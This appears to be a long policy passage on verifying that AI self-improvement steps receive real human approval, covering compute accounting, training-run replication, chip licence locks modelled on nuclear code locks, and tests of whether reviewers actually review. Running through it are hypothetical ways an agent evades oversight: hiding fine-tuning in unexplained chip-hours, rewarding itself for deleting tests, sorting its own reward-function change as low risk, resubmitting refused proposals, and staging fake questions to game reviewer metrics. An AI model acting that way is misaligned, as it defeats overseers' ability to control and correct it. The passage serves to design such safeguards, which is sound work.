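The approach has a more basic limitation for self-improvement because it aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data center, and an improved model may never need to leave. If the company's agents run in the building where the model was trained, they could use it there for months, and only the code it wrote would pass through the taps.

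### Repeating part of the run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposes a system that combines records on the chip with repeated calculations:

1. At random times, each chip's built-in software pauses the work, hashes the weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash where the owner can't change it.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every run, including the code, settings, data and checkpoints.
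3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The company produces a transcript that accounts for each hash.
5. The verifier repeats short segments of the training on trusted computers to check that the transcript is genuine.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so large runs are much easier to catch. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 chips, each storing a hash about once every ten days. For a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year if the run used 10^25 operations. They would have to examine about 13,300 a year for a run the size of the one that trained Chinchilla, a leading language model of 2022, which took about a seventeenth as much computing.

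To repeat a segment, the verifier starts from a checkpoint W₀, trains on the same data for the same number of steps and gets new weights Ŵ. The verifier then compares Ŵ with W, the next checkpoint in the company's transcript. The two rarely match exactly, because AI chips introduce small random errors. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch relative to how far the training moved the weights, and accept the segment if

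‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) < ε

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the company claims that the Tuesday run used the approved reward function throughout. Segments from before the crash should match, but later ones should not. If the crash came a third of the way through, the probability that five randomly chosen segments all come from before it is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. Even a segment from after the crash reveals the change only if the mismatch exceeds the tolerance. If the changed code affects only attempts in which the model deletes a test, a segment with few such attempts might pass.

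The idea of repeating sampled segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was designed for a different dispute, over whether a developer had trained a model or stolen it. A fake proof therefore counted as a threat only if it took less computing than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, including Hengrui Jia, who had also worked on the original method, showed that people could produce such fakes. The fakes exploited the verifier's tolerance for random error and its shortcut for choosing which segments to check. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a much better understanding of how training works.

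A company that wants to hide an unapproved improvement is harder to catch than a model thief. It can work from the true records of the run, and it may be willing to use more computing to produce a false transcript than it used for the training.

Choi and colleagues designed their checks on training data with such an opponent in mind, and tested them on language models with between 70 million and 1 billion weights. The checks caught transcripts that joined two unrelated runs, and others with invented checkpoints. For approvals, the most worrying case is probably a company that trains on undeclared data as well as the declared data. The test for recently seen examples can't find the extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating the affected segment of training can reveal it, and did so in an experiment where undeclared data made up only 5% of one segment. But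 the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues accept that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

The traces of recent examples were clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for models far bigger than those tested. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says these methods need further research before anyone can use them. In any case, the full protocol still doesn't cover the Tuesday run's reinforcement learning.

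### Accounting for every chip-hour

Repeating segments can check only the runs a company has declared. To look for undeclared runs, a verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the total computing available with the amount the declared work needed. The verifier first has to know how many chips the company has. Shavit suggests tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023.

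Take a company with 10,000 chips. Over 30 days it has

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If its declared work accounts for 6.8 million, the other 400,000, or 5.6%, are unexplained. Some chips may have broken down or waited for work, so a gap of this size does not prove that any work went undeclared.

The figure of 6.8 million is also uncertain. Chips rarely run at top speed, and the share of their capacity that they use productively, called utilization, can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. A verifier who knows how many operations the declared work required can estimate

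chip-hours needed = operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the verifier assumes a utilization of 40% and therefore accepts that the work took 6.8 million chip-hours. If the company's engineers achieved 50%, the work took only 5.44 million. That would leave another 1.36 million chip-hours for something else, more than three times the visible gap.

Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers assume high utilization to prevent this. But then an honest company may be unable to account for all of its chips' time. If the verifier assumes 50% and the company managed only 40%, the company can explain just 5.44 million chip-hours, and nearly a quarter of the month looks suspicious. The verifier could offer engineering help to make the company's programs more efficient, though a foreign government may be reluctant to improve a rival's training.

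Sensors could narrow the uncertainty, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea by measuring the current that flows into an AI chip. The monitor learned from recordings of declared work and flagged hidden training without false alarms. However, when the recordings included a little training, the monitor missed hidden training and still raised no false alarms, so its operator would have had no sign that it had failed. A company that was already training in secret when the verifier made the recordings could cause this without touching the monitor.

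Making enough sensors would also be a large manufacturing job. Accurate accounting might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. A verifier could instead use one for each rack of servers, but would have to accept larger errors.

### What fits into 400,000 chip-hours?

The unexplained chip-hours in the example equal about 555 chips running all month. The Tuesday run used 2,000 chips for nine days, or 432,000 chip-hours, so the unexplained hours are enough for a run almost as large. Shavit's figures imply that training Chinchilla from scratch would take about 160,000 chip-hours on H100 chips at full speed, or 320,000 at 50% utilization, so the unexplained hours would cover that too. Chinchilla is far behind current models, but the same computing could do much more if it were used to improve a model the company already had.

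Smaller steps are even harder to detect. Fine-tuning a model on 64 chips for a day would take 1,536 chip-hours, about 0.02% of the month's total, and 260 such runs would fit in the gap. Baker and colleagues say that sensors and taps suit situations where a small undeclared share is not a major concern. Shavit likewise leaves small runs and the fine-tuning of existing models outside his system. Exempting them from an approval rule is harder to justify, because nightly fine-tuning can add up to a large change.

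*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical restriction that would reduce the checking needed. A data center could connect its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups would need to train a model together. An inspector could confirm this setup from the wiring without seeing any code. The restriction would make large secret runs impractical on those chips, but one group could still do the fine-tuning in the example twice.

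A company could also do its research in small hidden runs and declare only the large run that uses the results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers a similar plan, in which a violator develops methods on secret clusters and then trains on monitored ones because they are larger. It proposes that inspectors review all the code for training on monitored clusters and look for new methods. The same review could help verify approvals. If a declared run relied on a method that appeared in none of the company's recorded experiments, a verifier could ask where it came from.

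Changes to prompts and tools don't leave a gap in the accounts, because they require no training, and testing them looks like ordinary use of the model. To find such a change, the verifier would have to look at the prompts and tools themselves.

### From a matching run to an approval

If all these methods worked, the verifier could establish which code, coding tasks and starting checkpoint the Tuesday run used, and compare their hashes with those on the engineer's approval form. A match would show that the chips ran what she approved. If the training seed came from the approval, the verifier could also confirm that the run started after she signed.

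But the chips would perform the same calculations whether the engineer had spent fifteen minutes looking for ways to cheat the reward function or had signed the form without opening the file. Hardware could record only the parts of her review that need computing. For example, if she repeated the agent's small trial to see whether the model weakened its tests, the job would use chip-hours and appear in the scheduler's log. A verifier could confirm that someone had run the check under her account, but not that she had read the results.

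## Can training be made impossible without approval?

Inspecting logs and chips can reveal an unapproved run only after it has started. A company could instead set up its chips to refuse a run until the right people approve it. The existence of the new coding model would then be evidence that someone had approved the Tuesday run. Taken literally, the Beijing red line also requires this kind of technical barrier.

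The verifier would then have to check whether the lock works, whether it covers all the company's chips, and who can open it. This may be less work than checking every run, but a flaw in the lock would cast doubt on all of them. The United States has used locks on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, and their history gives some idea of what can go wrong.

### Coded locks and the two-person rule

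A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without entering a particular code. Sandia National Laboratories' *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates its introduction to 1960. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered the devices for all American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. An accompanying memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the total cost at about $23 million.

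Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of difficulty:

1. stopping one deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a war;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

He expected the available equipment to work well against a lone individual and to deter troops. To make seized weapons useless, engineers would have to develop weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. Decades later, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) still described the locks as a way to "delay" unauthorized use.

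Some early locks were electromechanical switches that needed a preset number, and others were combination locks covering a socket for an arming plug. Later versions have longer codes and allow only a few wrong attempts. Someone who gets ten guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock.

A lock adds little if the people who look after the weapon also know the code. American missile crews therefore need a code from outside. For the Minuteman III missile, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command provide it, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. For weapons meant for NATO allies, an American unit keeps each weapon until valid orders arrive through both NATO and American commanders. But the lock itself does not enforce this separation. According to the White House memo, any level of command could hold the code, even the officer with custody of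 the weapon, who could then use the weapon as readily as before.

A separate safeguard, the two-person rule, requires at least two cleared people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, each of them must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized actions. Equipment design can help enforce the rule. In *Two-man rule*, Wellerstein (2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once.

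### Was the launch code 00000000?

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in U.S. silos, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on them until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles did have a kind of lock, a panel with eight dials in each underground launch center, and would not accept a launch command unless the panel supplied the right code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and the crews knew it.

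The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair answered with the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the dials would normally be at 00000000, and its launch checklist has a step for turning the unlocking switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds a step for entering the code. Blair also quotes an official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, about a 1977 program to remove the unlocking code from the launch centers. After that, crews could get the code only as part of a launch order.

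The manuals make Blair's account more convincing than the denial. The digits also matter less than where the code was kept. If it was in the launch center, the crew could unlock the missiles without anyone else's approval, even if the code was random. A verifier who tested the panel might have found nothing wrong, and would have had to ask who knew the code.

According to Blair, the Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one crew member nap during a shift and needed a technical safeguard to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Crews had been breaking the rule for years by sleeping on duty, and the Air Force had ignored it.

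### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, carrying six missiles with nuclear warheads that should not have been on board. The pilots didn't know. Nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The weapons were never armed, so the human checks failed, not the coded locks.

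The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of missiles, but the documents they used for daily work still listed the old set, which nobody had prepared for the flight. The crew that opened the storage building didn't check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should each have checked them again, but none did.

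These checks had been getting weaker for years. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but to save time, towing crews had started hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Missiles without warheads used to have placards and orange cones around them, but by 2007 Minot used a sheet of paper instead. Bomber units had also stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover. Some staff did not think an instruction to "verify" the contents meant they had to look.

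If four independent checks each miss a mistake one time in ten, all four miss it one time in 10,000. At Minot, however, everyone expected missiles without warheads, and each group may have assumed that an earlier one had looked. The Senate Armed Services Committee heard that about 25 people had failed in some duty, including a deputy maintenance chief who noticed the discrepancy and didn't report it. A towing crew at Barksdale finally found the warheads by following the procedure.

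Minot had usually done well in earlier inspections. An Air Force review found that some inspections were scheduled as much as 18 months ahead, so commanders could choose their best people and equipment. An AI company could do the same if a verifier announced well in advance which approvals it would examine.

### A lock for the Tuesday run

The simplest way to block unapproved training would be through the job scheduler. When the agent submits a job, the scheduler holds it until the required people have signed the approval form. The scheduler then checks the hashes on the form against the files that the job will load. If the job crashes and the agent changes the reward function before restarting it, the restarted job has to wait for a new approval.

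Requiring two signatures would be the closest equivalent of the two-person rule, but then one person's illness could stop all training. A threshold rule avoids this by requiring only k of n key holders, such as any three of five, to approve each run.

Cryptography can enforce this by splitting one signing key into five shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random quadratic formula with 7 as its constant term, such as

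f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

and gives the five holders the values f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders have enough information to recover the key, f(0). For the first three holders, the calculation is

3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 69 + 40 = 7

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Any two shares are then consistent with every possible key, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

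It would be unwise for the holders to put the key together, because whoever did so could keep a copy. With a threshold signature, they never have to. In one common scheme, the software computes a value h from the approval form, and each holder returns h raised to the power of their share. The software combines three of these answers:

(h^12)³ × (h^23)^(−3) × h^40 = h^7

The holders' answers combine into the same signature that the whole key would have produced, and the scheduler can check it with a single public key. The numbers are so large that nobody can feasibly work out the shares from the answers. The software that created the shares could have kept the key, but the holders can instead create their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

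If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each share, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three of the five is only about 0.12%. But if all five holders keep their shares on laptops that the same AI agent maintains, one break-in could be enough to get three.

The choice of holders determines what the signature proves. If three or more are employees, the company can approve its runs by itself. If only two are, every approval needs at least one outsider, such as an auditor or a government official. This kind of signature also doesn't reveal which three people signed. An approval record has to name a person, so each signer would have to add an ordinary signature too.

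### Chips that need a license

A scheduler is software that the company controls, and an administrator may be able to start a job without it. Some proposals would therefore put the lock in the chips, which would need a renewable license to keep working:

1. The manufacturer builds a secure counter and the licensing body's public key into each chip.
2. The licensing body signs a license that names the chips and allows a certain number of chip-hours.
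3. Each chip checks the signature and reduces its remaining allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

The licensing body could itself use a threshold signature, so that no single official could issue a license.

A license of this kind limits the amount of computing but not its purpose. The approval form for the Tuesday run allows ten days, but the run takes only nine, leaving 48,000 chip-hours, enough for 31 of the one-day fine-tuning runs on 64 chips described earlier. To prevent the leftover time from being used for unapproved runs, the license would have to name the approved code, and the chip would need attestation to confirm that it was running that code.

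The length of the license is also a compromise. If it lasts 30 days, an agent that takes over some chips on the first day can use them for the rest of the month. Daily licenses would shorten this period, but a company with 10,000 chips would need 300,000 license renewals over 30 days. Software would have to issue nearly all of them, and a person would have to approve them in large batches.

Most of this is still a proposal. Chipmakers sell attestation and threshold signatures are well understood, but no one has built a prototype of a lock that blocks large training runs until several parties sign. Chips already in data centers would lack the lock unless the manufacturer could add it through an update. METR's findings about agents' permissions at four leading companies suggest that even simpler barriers may be uncommon.

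### Would another state trust the lock?

A chip license gives whoever issues it the power to shut down someone else's data center. Nuclear locks have sometimes created a similar dependence. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had a large nuclear stockpile on its territory but not operational control, because the weapons depended on Russian codes and command systems. A lock can therefore restrain the people who have physical possession, at least for a while. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in 1994, so nobody learned how long the locks would have held.

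States have also shared the technology, with some difficulty. In the early 1970s, American scientists helped France by listening to accounts of French work on locks and saying when it was on the wrong track. In the early 1990s, the United States refused a Chinese request for help because helping might have revealed too much about American weapon design. Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons.

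In the mailing-list exchange *Open-source PAL* (Bellovin, 2007), Tim Dierks suggested a public, open-source design for nuclear weapon locks, because a state might not trust a lock from another country. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin doubted that this would be fruitful. An open design may be more practical for chips, since publishing the circuit that checks a license need not reveal much about the rest of the chip. A foreign state would still have to confirm that the chips in the data center match the published design.

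All these cases concern sharing locks, and there seems to be no public example of one state confirming that another state's locks work. The United States relied on its own units to keep custody of weapons stationed with its allies. The equivalent for AI would be foreign inspectors stationed in the data center, which a company with valuable secrets would probably resist.

### Why training is harder to lock

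There are few nuclear weapons, and they are almost never unlocked, so the procedures can be slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force changes the Minuteman launch codes once a year, and that the work at a missile site can take up to 20 hours. AI companies start training runs all the time. If a company has 10,000 runs a month and two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing every run, the reviews take 5,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 31 people. A large company could afford that, but careful review might take much longer than 15 minutes, and research would slow down while agents waited for approval.

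If only runs of 100,000 chip-hours or more needed approval, agents could divide a large run into smaller ones. The Tuesday run, for example, could become five jobs of 86,400 chip-hours, each starting from the previous one's final checkpoint. The scheduler should therefore count all training since the last approved checkpoint toward the limit. This would also catch nightly fine-tuning once the total reached the limit, but not changes to prompts or tools.

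Limiting attempts would be useful for AI too, though for a different reason. No agent will guess a modern signing key, but it could keep resubmitting a refused proposal with small changes and to different engineers. If each pair of reviewers has a 5% chance of approving a bad proposal, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of getting it through. The lock should show reviewers all earlier refusals, and perhaps require a more senior group to approve anything that two pairs have already rejected.

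Whoever runs the cluster may also be able to remove the lock, and an agent may do some of the work of installing, repairing and restarting the scheduler. The company will probably also want an emergency override. If the Tuesday run crashes at 3 a.m. and nobody can sign until 9, 2,000 chips lose 12,000 chip-hours. After a few such nights, engineers would be tempted to leave the code with the night shift, as the Minuteman crews had theirs in the launch center. An override may be necessary, but using it should create an entry in an outside log, because for that run the company is again relying on records instead of the lock.

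A model is also easier to steal than a warhead, since someone can copy its weights without removing the original. A lock on the company's chips can't stop a thief from training the copy on unlocked chips elsewhere. Encrypting the weights so that only licensed chips could decrypt them would make this harder.

Perhaps the biggest difference is who wants the lock. Kennedy wanted to prevent his own and allied forces from using weapons without permission, and American locks were never meant to stop a president. The nuclear precedent is therefore most relevant to a company that wants to control its agents and employees. It is much less relevant to a company whose managers want to avoid the approval rule, and less still to a government that helps them. A foreign state would have to worry about both the managers and the government, so it would want some of the signing keys kept outside the country.

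Adding signers doesn't help much if they rely on each other. Suppose each of two engineers would miss a flaw in the reward function one time in ten. If they review it independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second engineer accepts the first engineer's decision without checking half the time, the flaw gets through 5.5 times in a hundred. The company could reduce this risk by hiding each engineer's decision until both have decided, and by asking one to begin with the code and the other with the trial's outputs.

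## How can careful review be told from mere signing?

Two signatures on a proposal are better than one only if both engineers read what they sign. To tell whether a review was careful, a verifier has to look for evidence that the engineers read and questioned the proposal, or that they didn't have time to do either.

### Two cases of empty approval

In 2010, employees of large American mortgage companies admitted under oath that they had signed thousands of foreclosure documents a month without checking the loan files, a practice that became known as "robo-signing". The documents included sworn statements that the signer knew the facts. A single document usually looked normal. Lawyers for homeowners uncovered the practice by asking the signers how they did their work.

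Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In 2023, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed such rejections in batches, after a computer program compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that justified it. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

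Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a thorough review of each claim.

Some of the most damaging evidence against the health insurer Cigna came from a spreadsheet it used to manage its doctors. Every month, the company sent them a scorecard of how many of these cases they had cleared, and one doctor's total for January and February 2022 was 121,000. A patient saw only a signed letter stating that a test was not medically necessary. A verifier of AI approvals should ask for the figures the company uses to manage its reviewers, because managers need those figures to be right.

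### What a review leaves behind

The engineer received the Tuesday proposal at 3:50 and signed it at 4:05. Software could log when she opened the reward function and which of the trial's outputs she looked at. If the reward function has 400 lines and she had it open for 20 seconds, she can't have read it. If she had it open for 14 minutes, she may have read it closely or taken a phone call. Such logs are much better for ruling out a careful review than for confirming one.

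A series of reviews is more informative than a single one. An engineer who spends about four minutes on both a ten-line change and a thousand-line change is probably not reading the long one. But someone who knows the code well may have good reasons for being quick.

Questions and requests for changes are better evidence of careful review because they depend on what the proposal contains. Suppose the engineer asks whether the model could raise its score by weakening the tests, and the agent then makes the test files read-only. The company would have both her question and the changed code. But a reviewer could also request a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, so the verifier has to check whether the changes affected what the model would learn.

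A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because the proposals may simply be good. Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals deserve refusal, and that the engineer refuses exactly those. The chance that she approves 50 in a row is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

so 50 approvals in a row are weak evidence that she is careless. For 300 in a row the chance is only about 0.2%. But this assumes that the verifier knows how many of the proposals were bad, and finding that out would mean reviewing them again.

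A high refusal rate can mislead too. Cigna's doctors refused payment hundreds of thousands of times, but each time they were accepting the program's recommendation. The rate at which reviewers disagree with recommendations is more useful.

The same difficulty applies to a falling rate of corrections, which companies may want to report as good news. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it mid-task at a steadily falling rate for a year. The page treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and there is other evidence that the code has improved. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped checking.

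Personnel records can show whether the engineer has ever built a reward function. Whether she is free to refuse is harder to establish, and the best evidence is probably what happened after earlier refusals. If managers overruled nine out of ten within a day, she has little reason to refuse. A company where nobody has ever refused offers no such evidence, so a verifier would have to interview the staff without their managers present. A scorecard that counts cases cleared, like Cigna's, would also be a bad sign.

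Reviewers can fake any of these signs once they know someone is measuring them. If the rule is ten minutes per review, they can leave the file open for ten minutes. An agent can write a plausible question to go with each approval and submit a few obviously bad proposals for the reviewers to refuse. This is one reason to also test reviewers with planted flaws.

### What auditors want from a manager's review

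Financial auditors have a similar problem. Managers check many of the estimates in a company's accounts, such as the value of an investment that nobody trades, and sign to show they did. The auditors have to decide whether those checks would catch a serious mistake.

In October 2013, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, addressed this question in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), confirming that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. Asking the managers is not enough either. Auditors should look for evidence of how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences from expectations, and what the reviewer concluded. They should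 also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, the information the reviewer used, and how large a difference had to be before the reviewer investigated it.

This approach requires the reviewer to have an expectation. Before opening the results of the Tuesday run, the engineer could write down how much she expects partial credit to improve the small model. If the improvement is three times what she predicted, she has a reason to investigate, and the investigation will leave records that are harder to invent afterwards than a statement that she read the code.

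Under the same guidance, auditors must test the review itself, and can't infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. Similarly, if the Tuesday run produced a good coding model, that wouldn't show that the engineer had been careful. When a review relies on a computer-generated report, auditors must also test the controls that make the report accurate and complete. The agent's summary is such a report, so a verifier would want to know who checked it against the trial's outputs.

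Auditors themselves have often fallen short of these standards. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the PCAOB found in the years after 2010 that about 15% of the audits it inspected each year lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion on the company's internal controls. Some of these auditors had tested managers' reviews poorly.

Requiring more paperwork may not help distinguish careful review from mere signing. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' auditors. The accounting staff complained that auditors wanted ever more written detail about judgments. They said this detail led to more questions, which required more documents, with little benefit. The staff have an obvious interest in saying this because they have to write the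 documents, but an engineer who must justify every judgment could plausibly start writing to satisfy the auditor.

Some of the companies instead invited auditors to watch the meetings where managers discussed and made these judgments. An AI company could do the same for its largest training runs. People probably behave better when an outsider is watching, so one good meeting wouldn't prove much about the others. But a verifier could see whether the engineers understood the proposal and whether anyone dared to object. Fogarty and colleagues also heard that business leaders took reviews most seriously when they needed the results to run the business. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because a company has its own reasons to check a proposal that will occupy 2,000 chips for nine days.

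### How often do people approve what AI agents propose?

The best public data on people approving the work of AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In its manual mode, the tool asks for permission before it runs a command that the user hasn't already allowed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

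People also seem to ask for fewer checks as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. This could reflect justified trust or impatience.

The 97% figure doesn't distinguish careful review from mere signing either, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

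The testers had less at stake than an engineer at an AI company, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue, and an engineer who signs approval forms all day could be prone to both.

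Users behave very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it starts work, rejecting 39% of plans. The Tuesday proposal is more like a plan than a single command, so there is some reason to hope that engineers would engage with it. The figure doesn't show that users reject the right plans, and many rejections may only mean that the user wanted something else. But it suggests that a company would get more thought from its staff by asking them to approve fewer, larger things.

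### 3.6 minutes per change

A verifier can sometimes rule out careful review without looking at any individual approval. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a day to the code and data that produce its models, and 20 people review them for six hours each. The average time available per change is

20 × 6 × 60 / 2,000 = 3.6 minutes

If a proper review takes half an hour, the company would need about 167 reviewers. With 20, it can properly review 240 changes a day, or 12% of them. This calculation needs only a staff list and a count of changes, which a company might show an outsider more willingly than its code. But it gives only an average, so it can't show whether the reviewers spent an hour on each important change and ignored the rest.

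Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's daily code per engineer rose more than 45-fold between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, which suggests how quickly this problem can grow. Suppose each engineer spent 20 minutes a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024. Reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take 15 hours a day.

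There are several reasons not to take this literally. A few months earlier, Anthropic had put the increase at eight times for the second quarter, so either growth since then was extraordinarily fast or the two figures count different things. The company also warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, similarly notes that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. The number of improvement steps may therefore have grown much more slowly than the amount of code.

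More code means more work for reviewers, though, even when it adds little to research, because somebody has to read it to find out whether it does. Anthropic reported on the same page about recursive self-improvement that human code review had become a bottleneck. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers or review less carefully, and competition makes the last option tempting.

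### Can AI do some of the reviewing?

The usual reply is that people should review only the changes that matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code work without asking permission on all of his own coding, but checks each review it writes on his behalf because those reviews affect other teams. In the example above, if the 20 reviewers reviewed only the 100 riskiest changes each day, they would have 72 minutes for each.

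This makes careful review possible, but no human individually approves the other 1,900 changes, and the outcome depends on how the company sorts them. If an agent does the sorting, it could put a change to its own reward function in the low-risk group. It would be safer to sort by facts that software can check, such as whether a change touches a reward function or how many chips it will use. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the low-risk group to find risky changes that the sorting missed.

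Another way to save time is to have an AI system summarize each proposal. A good summary could direct the engineer to the lines that need thought, but the system that writes it also determines what she won't see. Suppose the trial on the small model produced 200 attempts, and the model deleted a test in three of them. If the summary omits this and the engineer opens ten attempts at random, she has only about a 14% chance of seeing one of the three. An automatic search of all 200 for changed test files would find them in seconds, if she thought to run it. The summary should therefore come from a different model than the proposal and link each statement to the code or output behind it so that she can check it.

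AI systems can also review changes, and for some purposes they are clearly better at it than a tired person. In the experiment with the paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. Anthropic uses the check by default for its own work with Claude Code, where it once stopped Claude from deleting jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips. A separate Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

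Adding a person after the AI reviewer may help less than expected. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. An expert with an hour for the review would presumably add more than these testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to important infrastructure.

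Whether a step reviewed by AI still has human approval depends on what the AI reviewer is allowed to decide. If it can only refuse proposals and a person decides on the rest, a person has approved every step that goes ahead. If it can approve proposals, the person has approved a procedure, much like the engineer whose script signed routine requests for her. That may be a sensible and even safer way to run a company, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires "explicit human approval" of each improvement.

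According to Europa Press, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models fully autonomously without meaningful human "oversight or understanding". This is a looser condition for relying on AI than that of Clymer and colleagues, who would require a compelling reason for trust. A company could meet Anthropic's condition and still leave most individual approvals to AI. The approval record should therefore show, for each step, whether a person examined the proposal or only accepted an AI reviewer's verdict.

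## Do approvers catch flaws planted to test them?

A verifier can test reviewers by having someone deliberately place defects, called seeded flaws, in the material under review and counting how often the reviewers refuse to approve it. This measures whether the review works, because reviewers can't object to a flaw they haven't noticed. Review logs record only activity, and an engineer can keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

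In the Tuesday example, a tester could alter the reward function so that the coding model also earns credit for tests it has deleted. The procedure might look like this:

1. The tester lists the planned tests, with a hash of each flawed proposal, and has an outside authority timestamp the list. The company then can't leave out the tests that its engineers failed.
2. Software blocks any job that relies on a listed proposal, even if somebody signs it.
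3. The proposal reaches the engineer through the normal queue, with a summary that looks like the agent's other summaries.
4. The tester records whether she refuses it and why, and then withdraws it.

The tester needs to know why the engineer refused the flawed proposal, because she might have refused it only to save chips, without seeing the flaw. The tester also needs to know how often she refuses sound proposals, since an engineer who refused every proposal would also refuse every flawed one.

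### Medical papers with planted errors

Medical journals ask outside experts to look for problems in papers before publication, and some have tested those experts. In 1998, Godlee et al. reported adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. One group of reviewers didn't know it was in a study, but the groups did not differ significantly.

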